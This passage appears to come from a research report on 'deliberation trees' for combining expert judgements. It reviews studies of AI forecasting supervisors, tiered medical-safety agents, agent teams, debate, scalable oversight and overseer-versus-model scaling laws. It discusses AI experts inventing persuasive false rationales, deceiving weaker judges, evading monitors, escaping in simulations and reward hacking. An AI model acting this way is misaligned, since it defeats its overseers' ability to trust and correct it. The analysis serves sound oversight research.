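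The obvious alternative, averaging the ten probabilities, is harder to beat than it looks. Suppose one run gives 100% and another gives 0%. Whichever is right gets a Brier score of 0 and the other gets 1, the worst possible, so their scores average 0.5. The average forecast, 50%, scores 0.25 whatever happens. More generally, the average forecast never scores worse than the individual forecasts on average, because the Brier score penalises large errors disproportionately.

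The report compares several ways of combining forecasts on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a standard test of forecasting. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast chosen at random | 0.1182 or 0.1199 |
| Supervisor picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor reads all ten and makes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Simple average | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
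| Supervisor also searches for evidence | 0.1125 |

When the supervisor had to pick one forecast, it did about as well as choosing at random. When it could read everything and write its own forecast, it scored 2.5% worse than the simple average. The model's reasoning showed that it gave too much weight to unusual opinions. The untrained supervisor that Yuan and colleagues tried also made forecasts worse, so being able to read and summarise doesn't seem to be enough to combine forecasts well.

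The most successful supervisor first identified where the ten forecasts disagreed, such as on how often similar events had happened in the past. It then ran searches to settle those points, wrote a new forecast, and rated its confidence in the change as high, medium or low. The system used the new forecast only if the confidence was high, and otherwise kept the simple average.

This may have worked better for two reasons. The supervisor could search to check which of two conflicting claims was correct, whereas a supervisor who only reads has to guess from how convincing they sound. The confidence rule also kept the supervisor from changing the average when it had found nothing decisive. The report doesn't test these features separately. A supervisor who couldn't search might also have done less damage under the same confidence rule.

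The supervisor's gain over the simple average is only 0.0015, or 1.3%, and it may not be real. The table gives two scores for a random forecast, from separate comparisons. These should be the same baseline, but they differ by 0.0017, which is more than the supervisor's gain. The report also gives the same score, 0.1076, for the complete system and for the simple average after a statistical correction that pushes forecasts away from 50%, so it is unclear whether the supervisor still helped once the system had made that correction.

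Another problem with searching is that it may reveal the answers to old questions. By the report's estimate, about 1.65% of search results contained some information from after the forecast date. Removing suspect forecasts hardly changed the overall score, but that check left out the supervisor's step. An average improvement of 0.0015 per question adds up to about 0.75 over 498 questions. The supervisor could have gained that much by finding the answers to three questions on which the average forecast was 50%.

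The test on 64 prediction-market questions was small, but it avoided this problem because nobody yet knew the answers. Once the questions closed soon afterwards, the system's score was 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. The difference between the system's two scores shows how much current information helps a forecaster, but not how much a second search helps a supervisor.

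The safest reading for the board is that a local supervisor needs some way to check disputed facts. Without one, a formula may produce a better probability than she can, and she could concentrate on the combined rationale instead. The experiment doesn't show how good that rationale would be, because the report scores only her final number.

### Passing medical cases upward

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, tested a multi-level system in which AI agents review the safety of medical cases and requests, playing roles such as nurse, physician and specialist.

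One agent reads the case and decides what expertise it needs, and another assigns agents with that expertise to up to three tiers. The first tier has at most three agents, the second at most two and the third at most one. Each agent rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical, states its confidence, explains its reasoning and says whether the case should go to the next tier. Agents in the same tier can discuss the case before they decide.

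One request is enough to start an escalation. The next tier can accept the case, or refuse it and send it back with comments. When the case stops moving between tiers, a final agent reads all the individual opinions, each tier's conclusions and summaries of its discussions, and gives the system's answer.

This design is closer to Garicano's knowledge hierarchy than to a deliberation tree, because easy cases stop at the bottom tier, whereas a deliberation tree sends every group's conclusion to the root. There are also at most six agents, so the final agent can read every opinion and the tiers don't have to condense hundreds of reports into a few.

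The table compares the system with the best of the study's other methods on five tests, all using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Test | What the AI system has to do | Tiered system | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench | Respond safely to unethical medical requests | 4.85 | 4.81 |
| Red teaming | Respond appropriately to difficult medical prompts | 64.6% | 60.6% |
| SafetyBench | Answer multiple-choice questions on health | 92.0% | 91.3% |
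| Medical Triage | Choose the action that fits a stated ethical principle | 62.0% | 57.1% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Resist harmful requests that combine text and images | 90.3% | 89.2% |

The tiered system led the other methods, which included single agents, votes and debates, on all five tests. Only its leads on red teaming and triage were large compared with the spread of the scores. With an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, it led on four of the five.

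#### Which tier mattered most

Kim, Jeong and colleagues removed agents from each tier and reran MedSafetyBench to see what each tier contributed. They report that safety fell most without the three agents in the first tier, less without the second tier, and least without the single agent in the third.

That order isn't surprising, since removing the first tier took out three agents and removing the third took out only one. The first-tier agents also decide which cases move up. If they settle 80 out of 100 cases themselves, most of the system's accuracy depends on them, however good the specialists above them are.

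The result is harder to interpret because the paper describes the MedSafetyBench score as a measure of harmfulness, for which lower is safer, but marks the highest score as the best. Kim, Jeong and colleagues most likely reversed the scale without saying so, but if they didn't, removing agents made the system safer.

They also varied which tiers used their strongest models. Using the strongest model in the first tier and weaker ones above it was almost as safe as using the strongest model in every tier. The opposite order was less safe. A board could make the same mistake of putting a weaker model first if it used a cheap one to decide which warnings deserved attention.

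The best place for a strong model depends on whether cases can stop before they reach the top. In a deliberation tree, no group can settle the board's question on its own, so every conclusion has to pass through the higher supervisors, whose errors affect more of the answer. The finding therefore doesn't mean that the best supervisors in such a tree belong at the bottom.

#### Why confident agents asked for human review

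The system could also refer a case to a person for review, and it tended to do so when its agents were more confident rather than less. Agents that were more than 90% confident had mostly rated the risk as high or critical.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but it makes more sense given that the confidence refers to the agent's own rating. An agent that is very sure a case is dangerous has good reason to involve a person, so a rule that sent only uncertain cases upward would hold back the clearest warnings. Similarly, a local supervisor who is 95% sure that criminals will misuse the new system has more reason to alert the board than one who is 50% sure.

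The result is weaker evidence that the confidence figures are informative. Language models often overstate their confidence, and an agent that outputs 0.9 for nearly every serious case would produce the same pattern.

Six doctors also judged how the system handled 20 triage cases. They agreed moderately on whether each case needed human review, with an intraclass correlation of 0.61, where 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed much less on whether the final recommendation was appropriate (0.26), and not at all on how confident they were that the system had dealt with the main safety risks (−0.10). If a board asked specialists to check its local supervisors, the specialists could disagree in the same way, even if they worked carefully.

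The paper reports that feedback from doctors raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%. If both figures come from the same 20 cases, the difference is four cases.

### Agent teams with and without a coordinator

In a second study with the same lead author, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of organising a team. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, and tried to give each team about as much computing as a single agent working alone.

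In a centralised team, a coordinator divided the task, read the other agents' findings and combined them. In a decentralised team, the agents debated and looked for a consensus. In an independent team, the agents worked separately, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. A hybrid team had a coordinator but also let agents talk to one another. None of these teams had more than one level of supervision.

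The table shows the average success rate of a single agent and of a centralised team.

| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | about 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Common business tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Working in a computer's command line | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
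| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The centralised team was far better on financial analysis and equal or worse on everything else. Decentralised teams did somewhat better than centralised ones on the web searches (34.7%) and the business tasks (66.4%). Averaged across all tasks and team structures, teams performed 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied enormously.

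The records of the agents' work help explain the two extremes. For the financial task, one agent could study regulation and news, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, and the coordinator could then combine their findings. For the Minecraft task, which was to make objects from materials, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the object. The team had one agent research the recipe and another check the materials, which all of them could already see. The extra messages used up computing that the team needed for the work.

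The board's question is more like the financial task, because experts can study different evidence at the same time. But the coordinator gave each agent a different part of the task, whereas the experts in a deliberation tree all judge the same claim. The gain on the financial task therefore shows that dividing up the research helps, but not necessarily that having a supervisor combine the conclusions does. The independent teams also gained at least 57% on that task, although no one compared their findings.

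Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This fits the software and planning results, but decentralised teams still gained 5.6% on the business tasks, where a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time. The threshold is better treated as a rough tendency, because it also depends on the estimated effect of adding agents, which could be positive or negative (0.040, 95% confidence interval −0.074 to 0.155).

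If the tendency is real, teams will become less useful on any given task as models improve. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, and newer models probably pass the threshold on more of these tasks. A tree would still have the advantage that people can check its parts, but the study didn't measure this.

The paper's support for having a coordinator check the work may also be weaker than it appears. It reports that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in centralised ones. These figures use records of what the agents did to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Measured more directly, by the rate of failed tasks, teams made about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as single agents.

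The comparison also does not show that a coordinator is better than a formula, because the independent team's outputs went into the final answer without a vote or an average. This omission is important because the simple average did well against two of the three supervisors in *AIA Forecaster*.

### Groups of different models

The experts in a tree could be copies of one model or a mixture of several. Most of the evidence on mixtures comes from studies that combine forecasts by formula.

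When two weaker forecasters together matched a stronger one in tests by Peng and colleagues, the weight given to each forecaster mattered, but the pair didn't need to include one nearly as good as the best forecaster. Correcting each forecaster separately for being too bold or too cautious couldn't generally explain the gain. Pairs made up only of models with openly available weights could also do well, which would help a board that couldn't send confidential test results to an outside company.

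Peng and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Douven that combined the forecasts of 15 language models. Combination rules trained on past questions did better than any individual model and standard ways of averaging. Disagreement between the models was an important source of the gain. A supervisor should therefore record how far her experts disagreed, which a single combined probability doesn't show.

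Mixing people with AI systems may help less as the AI systems improve. In another 2026 study that Peng and colleagues cite, Jeddi and others report that more accurate language models make forecasts closer to those of human crowds. A board therefore can't assume that its AI and human experts supply independent evidence.

*AIA Forecaster* gives an example of a less accurate forecast improving a more accurate one. On 1,610 harder questions taken from prediction markets, the paper's forecasting system scored 0.1258 and the market price scored 0.1106 (lower is better). A combination with about a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106, slightly better than the market alone.

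There is less evidence on how different models respond to one another's reasons. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (late 2025) had groups of three language models review one another's forecasts on 202 questions and then revise their own. Error fell by about 4% in groups of three different models with the same background information, but groups of three copies of one model didn't improve.

Copies of one model can still learn from one another if they have read different documents, as the agents in Li and colleagues' experiment had. If this pattern holds, members of a group need to differ in either evidence or training to learn from one another, and if a board gives nine copies of a model the same files, eight of their reports may be unnecessary.

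Some models may also be poor at learning from an exchange. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* draws its main conclusion, stated in the title, from a study of judges who choose between two competing statements. Saving money on local supervisors may therefore be a mistake, because a cheap model might be able to summarise nine rationales yet fail to revise its judgement when one of them shows that it is wrong.

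### Several levels, paid reasons and dishonest experts

None of these experiments passed beliefs and rationales through several levels of supervisors who each had to shorten what they received. The tiered medical system has up to three levels, but its final agent reads every opinion. Going from one level to three could make a large difference. In *AIA Forecaster*, the supervisor that could only read made the score 2.5% worse than the simple average, and the one that could also search made it 1.3% better. If those changes repeated at each of three levels, the board would end up about 8% worse off with read-only supervisors and about 4% better off with supervisors that could search. These figures are only illustrative, because a supervisor who reads nine combined reports has a different task from one who reads nine originals.

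None of these experiments used the deliberation mechanism's payments. The people in Buenos Aires talked because a speaker on stage asked them to, and the AI agents explained themselves because they were instructed to. We therefore don't know whether the payments would lead experts to write useful rationales or ones just good enough to make the supervisor accept their number.

The groups in Buenos Aires had no reason to lie about the height of a tower. Some tests of the medical system included agents instructed to play down risks, and safety fell as more of them were added. But those agents followed a fixed instruction and had nothing to gain. An engineer whose bonus depends on a release, by contrast, can learn what her supervisor checks and lie only about the finding that matters.

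## Can such a tree oversee AI systems that know more than their supervisors?

A careful supervisor may catch an engineer's lie about a finding she understands. The hardest objection to using the tree for AI oversight is that she may have no way to catch an AI expert's mistakes or lies if she can't understand its explanation.

The objection assumes that the tree works only if supervisors can tell a good rationale from a bad one. In the model of Srinivasan and colleagues, the supervisor has no information of her own and copies a truthful expert. Her one defence is to ignore a rationale that doesn't fit the stated belief, and a capable liar can easily make the two fit. Srinivasan and colleagues say the model could give her private information, but knowing a few extra facts wouldn't enable her to judge an argument she can't follow.

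The next premise is that experts who are much more capable than their supervisors can write persuasive bad rationales. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives some evidence for this. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the true statement from pairs about scientific and technological developments 84% of the time. It then questioned a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to defend one statement in each pair whether or not it was true. After the questioning, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to 77%.

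If both premises hold, confidence in an error can grow as it moves up the tree. Suppose AI experts in nine groups give the same false argument in different words, and each local supervisor counts it as +1.0 in log odds, raising that group's probability from 50% to 73%. A higher supervisor who mistakes the nine reports for independent findings adds them up to 9.0, or 99.99%, without any valid evidence. Checking doesn't always help. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

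### Can rival experts correct a false explanation?

Srinivasan and colleagues expect later experts to correct a misleading rationale. They can do so only if at least one of these experts knows it is misleading and the supervisor recognises who is right.

Experiments on debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers before a judge, suggest that this format can help human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the participants judged topics they knew little about, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate, but went from 51% to 49% when they questioned a single AI expert instead. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

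Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, offer an explanation for such differences. One AI model answered a programming or logic problem, a second copy of it criticised or endorsed the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points compared with hearing only the answering model. (The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.) In the other two pairs, the critic made almost no difference. Critics helped when they were better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what they said.

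In one successful case, a program was supposed to check whether a branching structure could have a given total size, but it accepted totals that were too small. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and approved the program. The critic pointed out that a structure with three points must have a total of at least five, but the program would accept a total of three. The judge could verify this and rejected the program. In a case from one of the unsuccessful pairs, the critic correctly warned that a program failed on an input of zero, but the judge dismissed the warning by citing a special case that wasn't in the code.

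A local supervisor could therefore ask a rival expert for one specific, checkable flaw in each important rationale. She probably doesn't need to arrange a long argument, because in the three successful pairs the judge reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time whether or not it saw the rebuttals. But a judge has fewer ways to test an estimate of whether criminals will misuse a system than to test a program or the answer to a logic puzzle.

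Rival models could also cooperate. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this on difficult questions where two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The models looked for the premise or step that caused their disagreement, and each could switch to the other's answer. A weaker judge then chose the right answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate.

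The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who always copied the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, and the debate result is no better than choosing between the two answers at random. The judge also did very little, since the models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and the judge adopted nearly every answer they agreed on. Most of its mistakes must therefore have been what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, in which both models agree on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are honest, and the advantage over debate disappeared with stronger judges.

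This method could be used within one group, between two experts with very different beliefs. But it removes their disagreement, which is one of the few warnings available to a supervisor who can't follow the arguments. Her combined report should therefore include what the experts believed before they talked.

#### When the supervisor already leans one way

Even a correct rival may fail to persuade a supervisor who has made up her mind, because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four two-option questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, with help from a chatbot. They knew the chatbot was usually right, and it was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

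After talking to the chatbot, the participants were right 71% of the time, less often than the chatbot itself. When the chatbot was wrong, they still moved towards its answer by 0.8 in log odds on average. Half of them also saw arguments for both options before the conversation. This reduced the shift towards the chatbot's answer from 1.6 to 1.1 over all questions and made people more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but it didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy.

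A supervisor in a tree has a similar problem, because each report states the expert's conclusion as well as the reasons. She could read the best argument on each side and write down her own estimate before looking at the expert's conclusion.

Having several supervisors judge the same reports may help, provided they don't simply persuade each other. When people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* judged a debate separately, a vote weighted by their confidence was right 65% of the time, up from 46% before the debate. Discussing the debate in groups added nothing to what they had learnt from reading it.

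Discussion was riskier among copies of one AI model than among different models. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 17% of the time and corrected a wrong one 9% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11% and 28%. The researchers had planted the false beliefs through instructions, so a model that held out may only have been following those instructions. Even so, a group with several AI supervisors should use different models or have the supervisors vote without conferring.

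### Do rewards keep abler experts honest?

A supervisor can pay an AI expert by results without understanding its reasoning. If the expert assigns a probability of 95% to many claims, the principal can wait for the outcomes and check whether about 95% of them prove true. With a long record of such checks, the principal could rely on the expert's beliefs without following its reasons. This is the best reply to the objection when the new question resembles those in the record.

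Payment does much less to keep an expert's reasons honest, and an able expert may even earn more by inventing them. Suppose an expert rightly believes a claim is 95% likely, and the supervisor is at 50%. His true explanation is so difficult that it moves her only to 60%, while a simple false one would move her to 95%. Before the multiplier, he can expect to earn 0.16 from the true explanation and 0.49 from the false one. He would lose this incentive to invent an explanation if the supervisor copied his belief, as in the model of Srinivasan and colleagues.

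AI models can already reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Elasky and colleagues collected new mathematics olympiad problems and found that models still gave correct answers after nonsensical intermediate steps. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies models that learn from another AI's feedback, acknowledges that its accuracy measure counts only the final answer, so it could miss similar errors. Its judge was weaker than the model it supervised, but the two had similar designs and training data. A much wider gap in ability between people and AI systems might cause different kinds of failure.

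An expert can also mislead without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that the framing of true evidence can shape how a supervisor interprets it and influence her later judgements. A supervisor who reads that 18 of 20 safeguards held may be less worried than one who reads that two of 20 failed. The log score would penalize an expert for a framing that made her belief about the present claim less accurate, but not for the framing's effect on how she judged the next claim.

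### Does each supervisor have less to judge?

The tree reduces the number of reports each supervisor reads, but it doesn't make any report easier to understand. A local supervisor reads nine explanations instead of 729, but each may still contain a complete argument about the board's question, which she may be unable to follow.

Breaking an argument into pieces helps if a supervisor can check them. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a person with limited time can rely on such checks. Each passed check adds evidence for a claim, and a failed check ends the review. Their calculation requires each check to have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI system answers. Choosing at random what to check can provide that minimum.

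For example, suppose an AI expert cites 1,000 test records in its rationale and misreports at least 50. One random check has at least a 5% chance of finding an error, so 59 checks would miss every error less than 5% of the time. These checks would probably miss a single error, as would the board's spot checks on local supervisors. More checks also give the supervisor more chances to make a mistake. If she wrongly fails 1% of accurate records, a completely accurate rationale would pass all 59 checks only 55% of the time.

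Random checks work better for facts than for reasoning, because all 1,000 records may be accurate and still not support the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues recall that Ought's judges, who each saw only one step of an argument, caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### How the alternatives divide the work

Other proposals for scalable oversight try to make the judgement itself easier. In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person splits a hard question into easier ones. For the board's question, these might include which safeguards an attacker would have to defeat and how many criminals have the skill to do so. Copies of an AI model answer these easier questions, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly,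 and the person can use it on harder questions.

Recursive reward modelling, proposed by Jan Leike and colleagues in the same year, focuses on evaluating work. A reward model learns to predict which outputs people prefer, and its ratings are used to train another model. Models trained this way can then help people evaluate harder work, such as a long report on cyber attacks. One might check the citations while another looks for errors in the code. People's evaluations are then used to train the next model, which can help with even harder work.

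Debate reduces the work of judging an argument. As *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains, the debaters usually follow one disputed branch of the argument down to smaller and smaller problems, and people judge only the last one. If an argument splits into nine parts at each of three levels, it has 729 basic steps, but the judge has to settle only one. In theory, debaters with unlimited computing power could use this method to settle questions whose full proofs would be far too long for the judge to read.

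In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted supervisor of a still stronger one.

| Method | What goes up to the top | Who chooses the questions | What the top supervisor must judge | Possible use in one group of a deliberation tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation tree | Beliefs and combined rationales | The principal, who asks everyone the same question | Whether a few rationales are sound and what they share | |
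| Iterated amplification | Answers to subquestions | The person or model that splits the task | Whether the subquestions cover the problem and how to combine the answers | Breaking up one difficult rationale |
| Recursive reward modelling | Assistants' evaluations of the work | The people who design the evaluation tasks | Whether the work is good, given the assistants' help | Training assistants for the local supervisor |
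| Debate | One disputed step, with arguments on both sides | The debaters | Who is right about that step | Settling a dispute between two experts |
| Nested oversight | Nothing, because trust passes from weaker models to stronger ones | The designers of each check | Whether the first, slightly stronger model is trustworthy | None, but it could supply supervisors for the tree |

None of these methods removes the need for human judgement. The top supervisor in amplification can go wrong by leaving out an important subquestion, even if every answer she receives is correct. A debate judge has much less to read than a safety board, but she relies on one debater to find the weak point and on both to describe it fairly.

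### Flaws that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can win if her argument contains an error that her opponent can't locate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a debater who splits a problem into many subproblems and gives a wrong answer to only one of them. Finding the wrong answer would take more computation than either debater has, so even the dishonest debater may not know where it is.

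Prime numbers give an example. A computer can quickly test whether a large number is prime, but nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to find the factors of one that isn't. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range is empty, although one contains a factor. Bob runs the quick test and knows she is wrong. But the debate requires him to choose one range to dispute, and a guess has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

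In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives a probability for every subclaim instead. If he gives each of 1,000 ranges a 99.9% chance of being empty, he expects one to contain a factor, so he can reject the overall claim without knowing which range it is. Alice can gain only by showing that particular probabilities are wrong, which she can't do if she doesn't know where the factor is either. Buhl and colleagues note that this protocol works only when small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Otherwise, it gives no answer.

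Bob's task here is easier in the deliberation tree than in basic debate, because he doesn't have to find the flaw. He can report a belief close to zero and explain the quick test in his rationale. The supervisor then has to recognise that one test outweighs 1,000 plausible subclaims. In mathematics she can run the test herself, but in an argument about cyber attacks, Bob may have only a well-founded suspicion, which could look weak beside Alice's long and detailed case.

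Even a debate protocol that solved this problem wouldn't fully suit the board's decision. Buhl and colleagues argue that debate training could limit the share of a model's answers that are wrong, if human judgements are reliable enough and several open problems can be solved. They therefore focus on settings where a few mistakes do little damage. The board's decision is not such a setting, because being right about later systems can't make up for releasing a dangerous one.

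### Supervising stronger models in small steps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the gap in ability between AI models. They used four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent: finding a secret culprit in the party game Mafia, choosing the right side in a debate, detecting malicious code, and preventing an AI system from escaping in a simulated company.

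Engels and colleagues rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage is expected to win ten games out of eleven. They estimated how skill in each game rises with general ability, then calculated how often oversight would succeed with the best number of steps. With a 400-point gap between the first overseer and the final model, the overseers would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% with malicious code and 9.4% in the escape simulation. The debate figure is hardly encouraging, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success becomes less likely as the final model gets stronger.

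Adding steps makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. The table applies Engels and colleagues' formula to games in which skill rises point for point with general ability. The second column gives the overseer's advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, which depends on whether the game makes oversight or cheating easier.

| Gap in general ability | Overseer's advantage at equal ability | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
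|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| 400 | 400 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| 1,200 | 800 | 9.1% | 57.7% | 75.1% | 80.3% |

If the overseer has no built-in advantage, one step is best and even that usually fails. With a large advantage, small steps can bridge a wide gap. In the last row, success peaks at 83% with seven steps. Finding tasks that favour the overseer therefore matters more than adding levels.

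These figures are calculations, because Engels and colleagues ran only single steps. Multiplying the chances of success assumes that one step's result doesn't affect the next. That may not hold in practice, because a model that deceived its overseer could then approve a dangerous successor.

The levels of a deliberation tree don't automatically form this kind of ladder, because the scheme doesn't specify how able each supervisor must be. The board could build one by using its strongest AI supervisors directly above the experts and weaker ones closer to the top. With three levels of supervisors, a 1,200-point gap between the board and the experts would become three gaps of 400. The board would need reason to trust the stronger supervisors before relying on them. It would also put weaker models just below the root, where a supervisor's mistakes affect reports from the most experts.

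### Specialists who can only rule answers out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* studies cases where specialists may only be able to say that an answer is wrong. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what illness a patient has but can say that it isn't heart disease. Many such judgements can be enough to estimate how often an AI system is right, even if nobody knows the correct answer to any single case.

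Suppose each case has ten possible diagnoses, and a specialist rules out one of the nine wrong ones at random. If the AI system's diagnosis is wrong, the specialist has a one-in-nine chance of ruling it out. So if specialists contradict the system in 5% of cases, it must be wrong in about 9 × 5% = 45% of them. In this example, the estimate would need about 16 times as many cases to be as precise as one based on known diagnoses. It would be inaccurate if specialists ruled out some wrong answers more often than others.

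The board could use this method to measure the accuracy of its AI experts on earlier multiple-choice problems, and give more weight to those that did well. The method is less useful for the board's own question, which has only two answers, because anyone who could rule one out would already know the other was right.

Inside a group, though, a local supervisor could send each step of an AI expert's argument to a specialist in the relevant field, and refuse to rely on any step that the specialist ruled out. An argument that passed these checks might still be wrong. For example, a banking specialist and a network engineer could each find nothing wrong with their own part of it, even though the expert had made a mistaken assumption about how a bank's network would behave during an attack.
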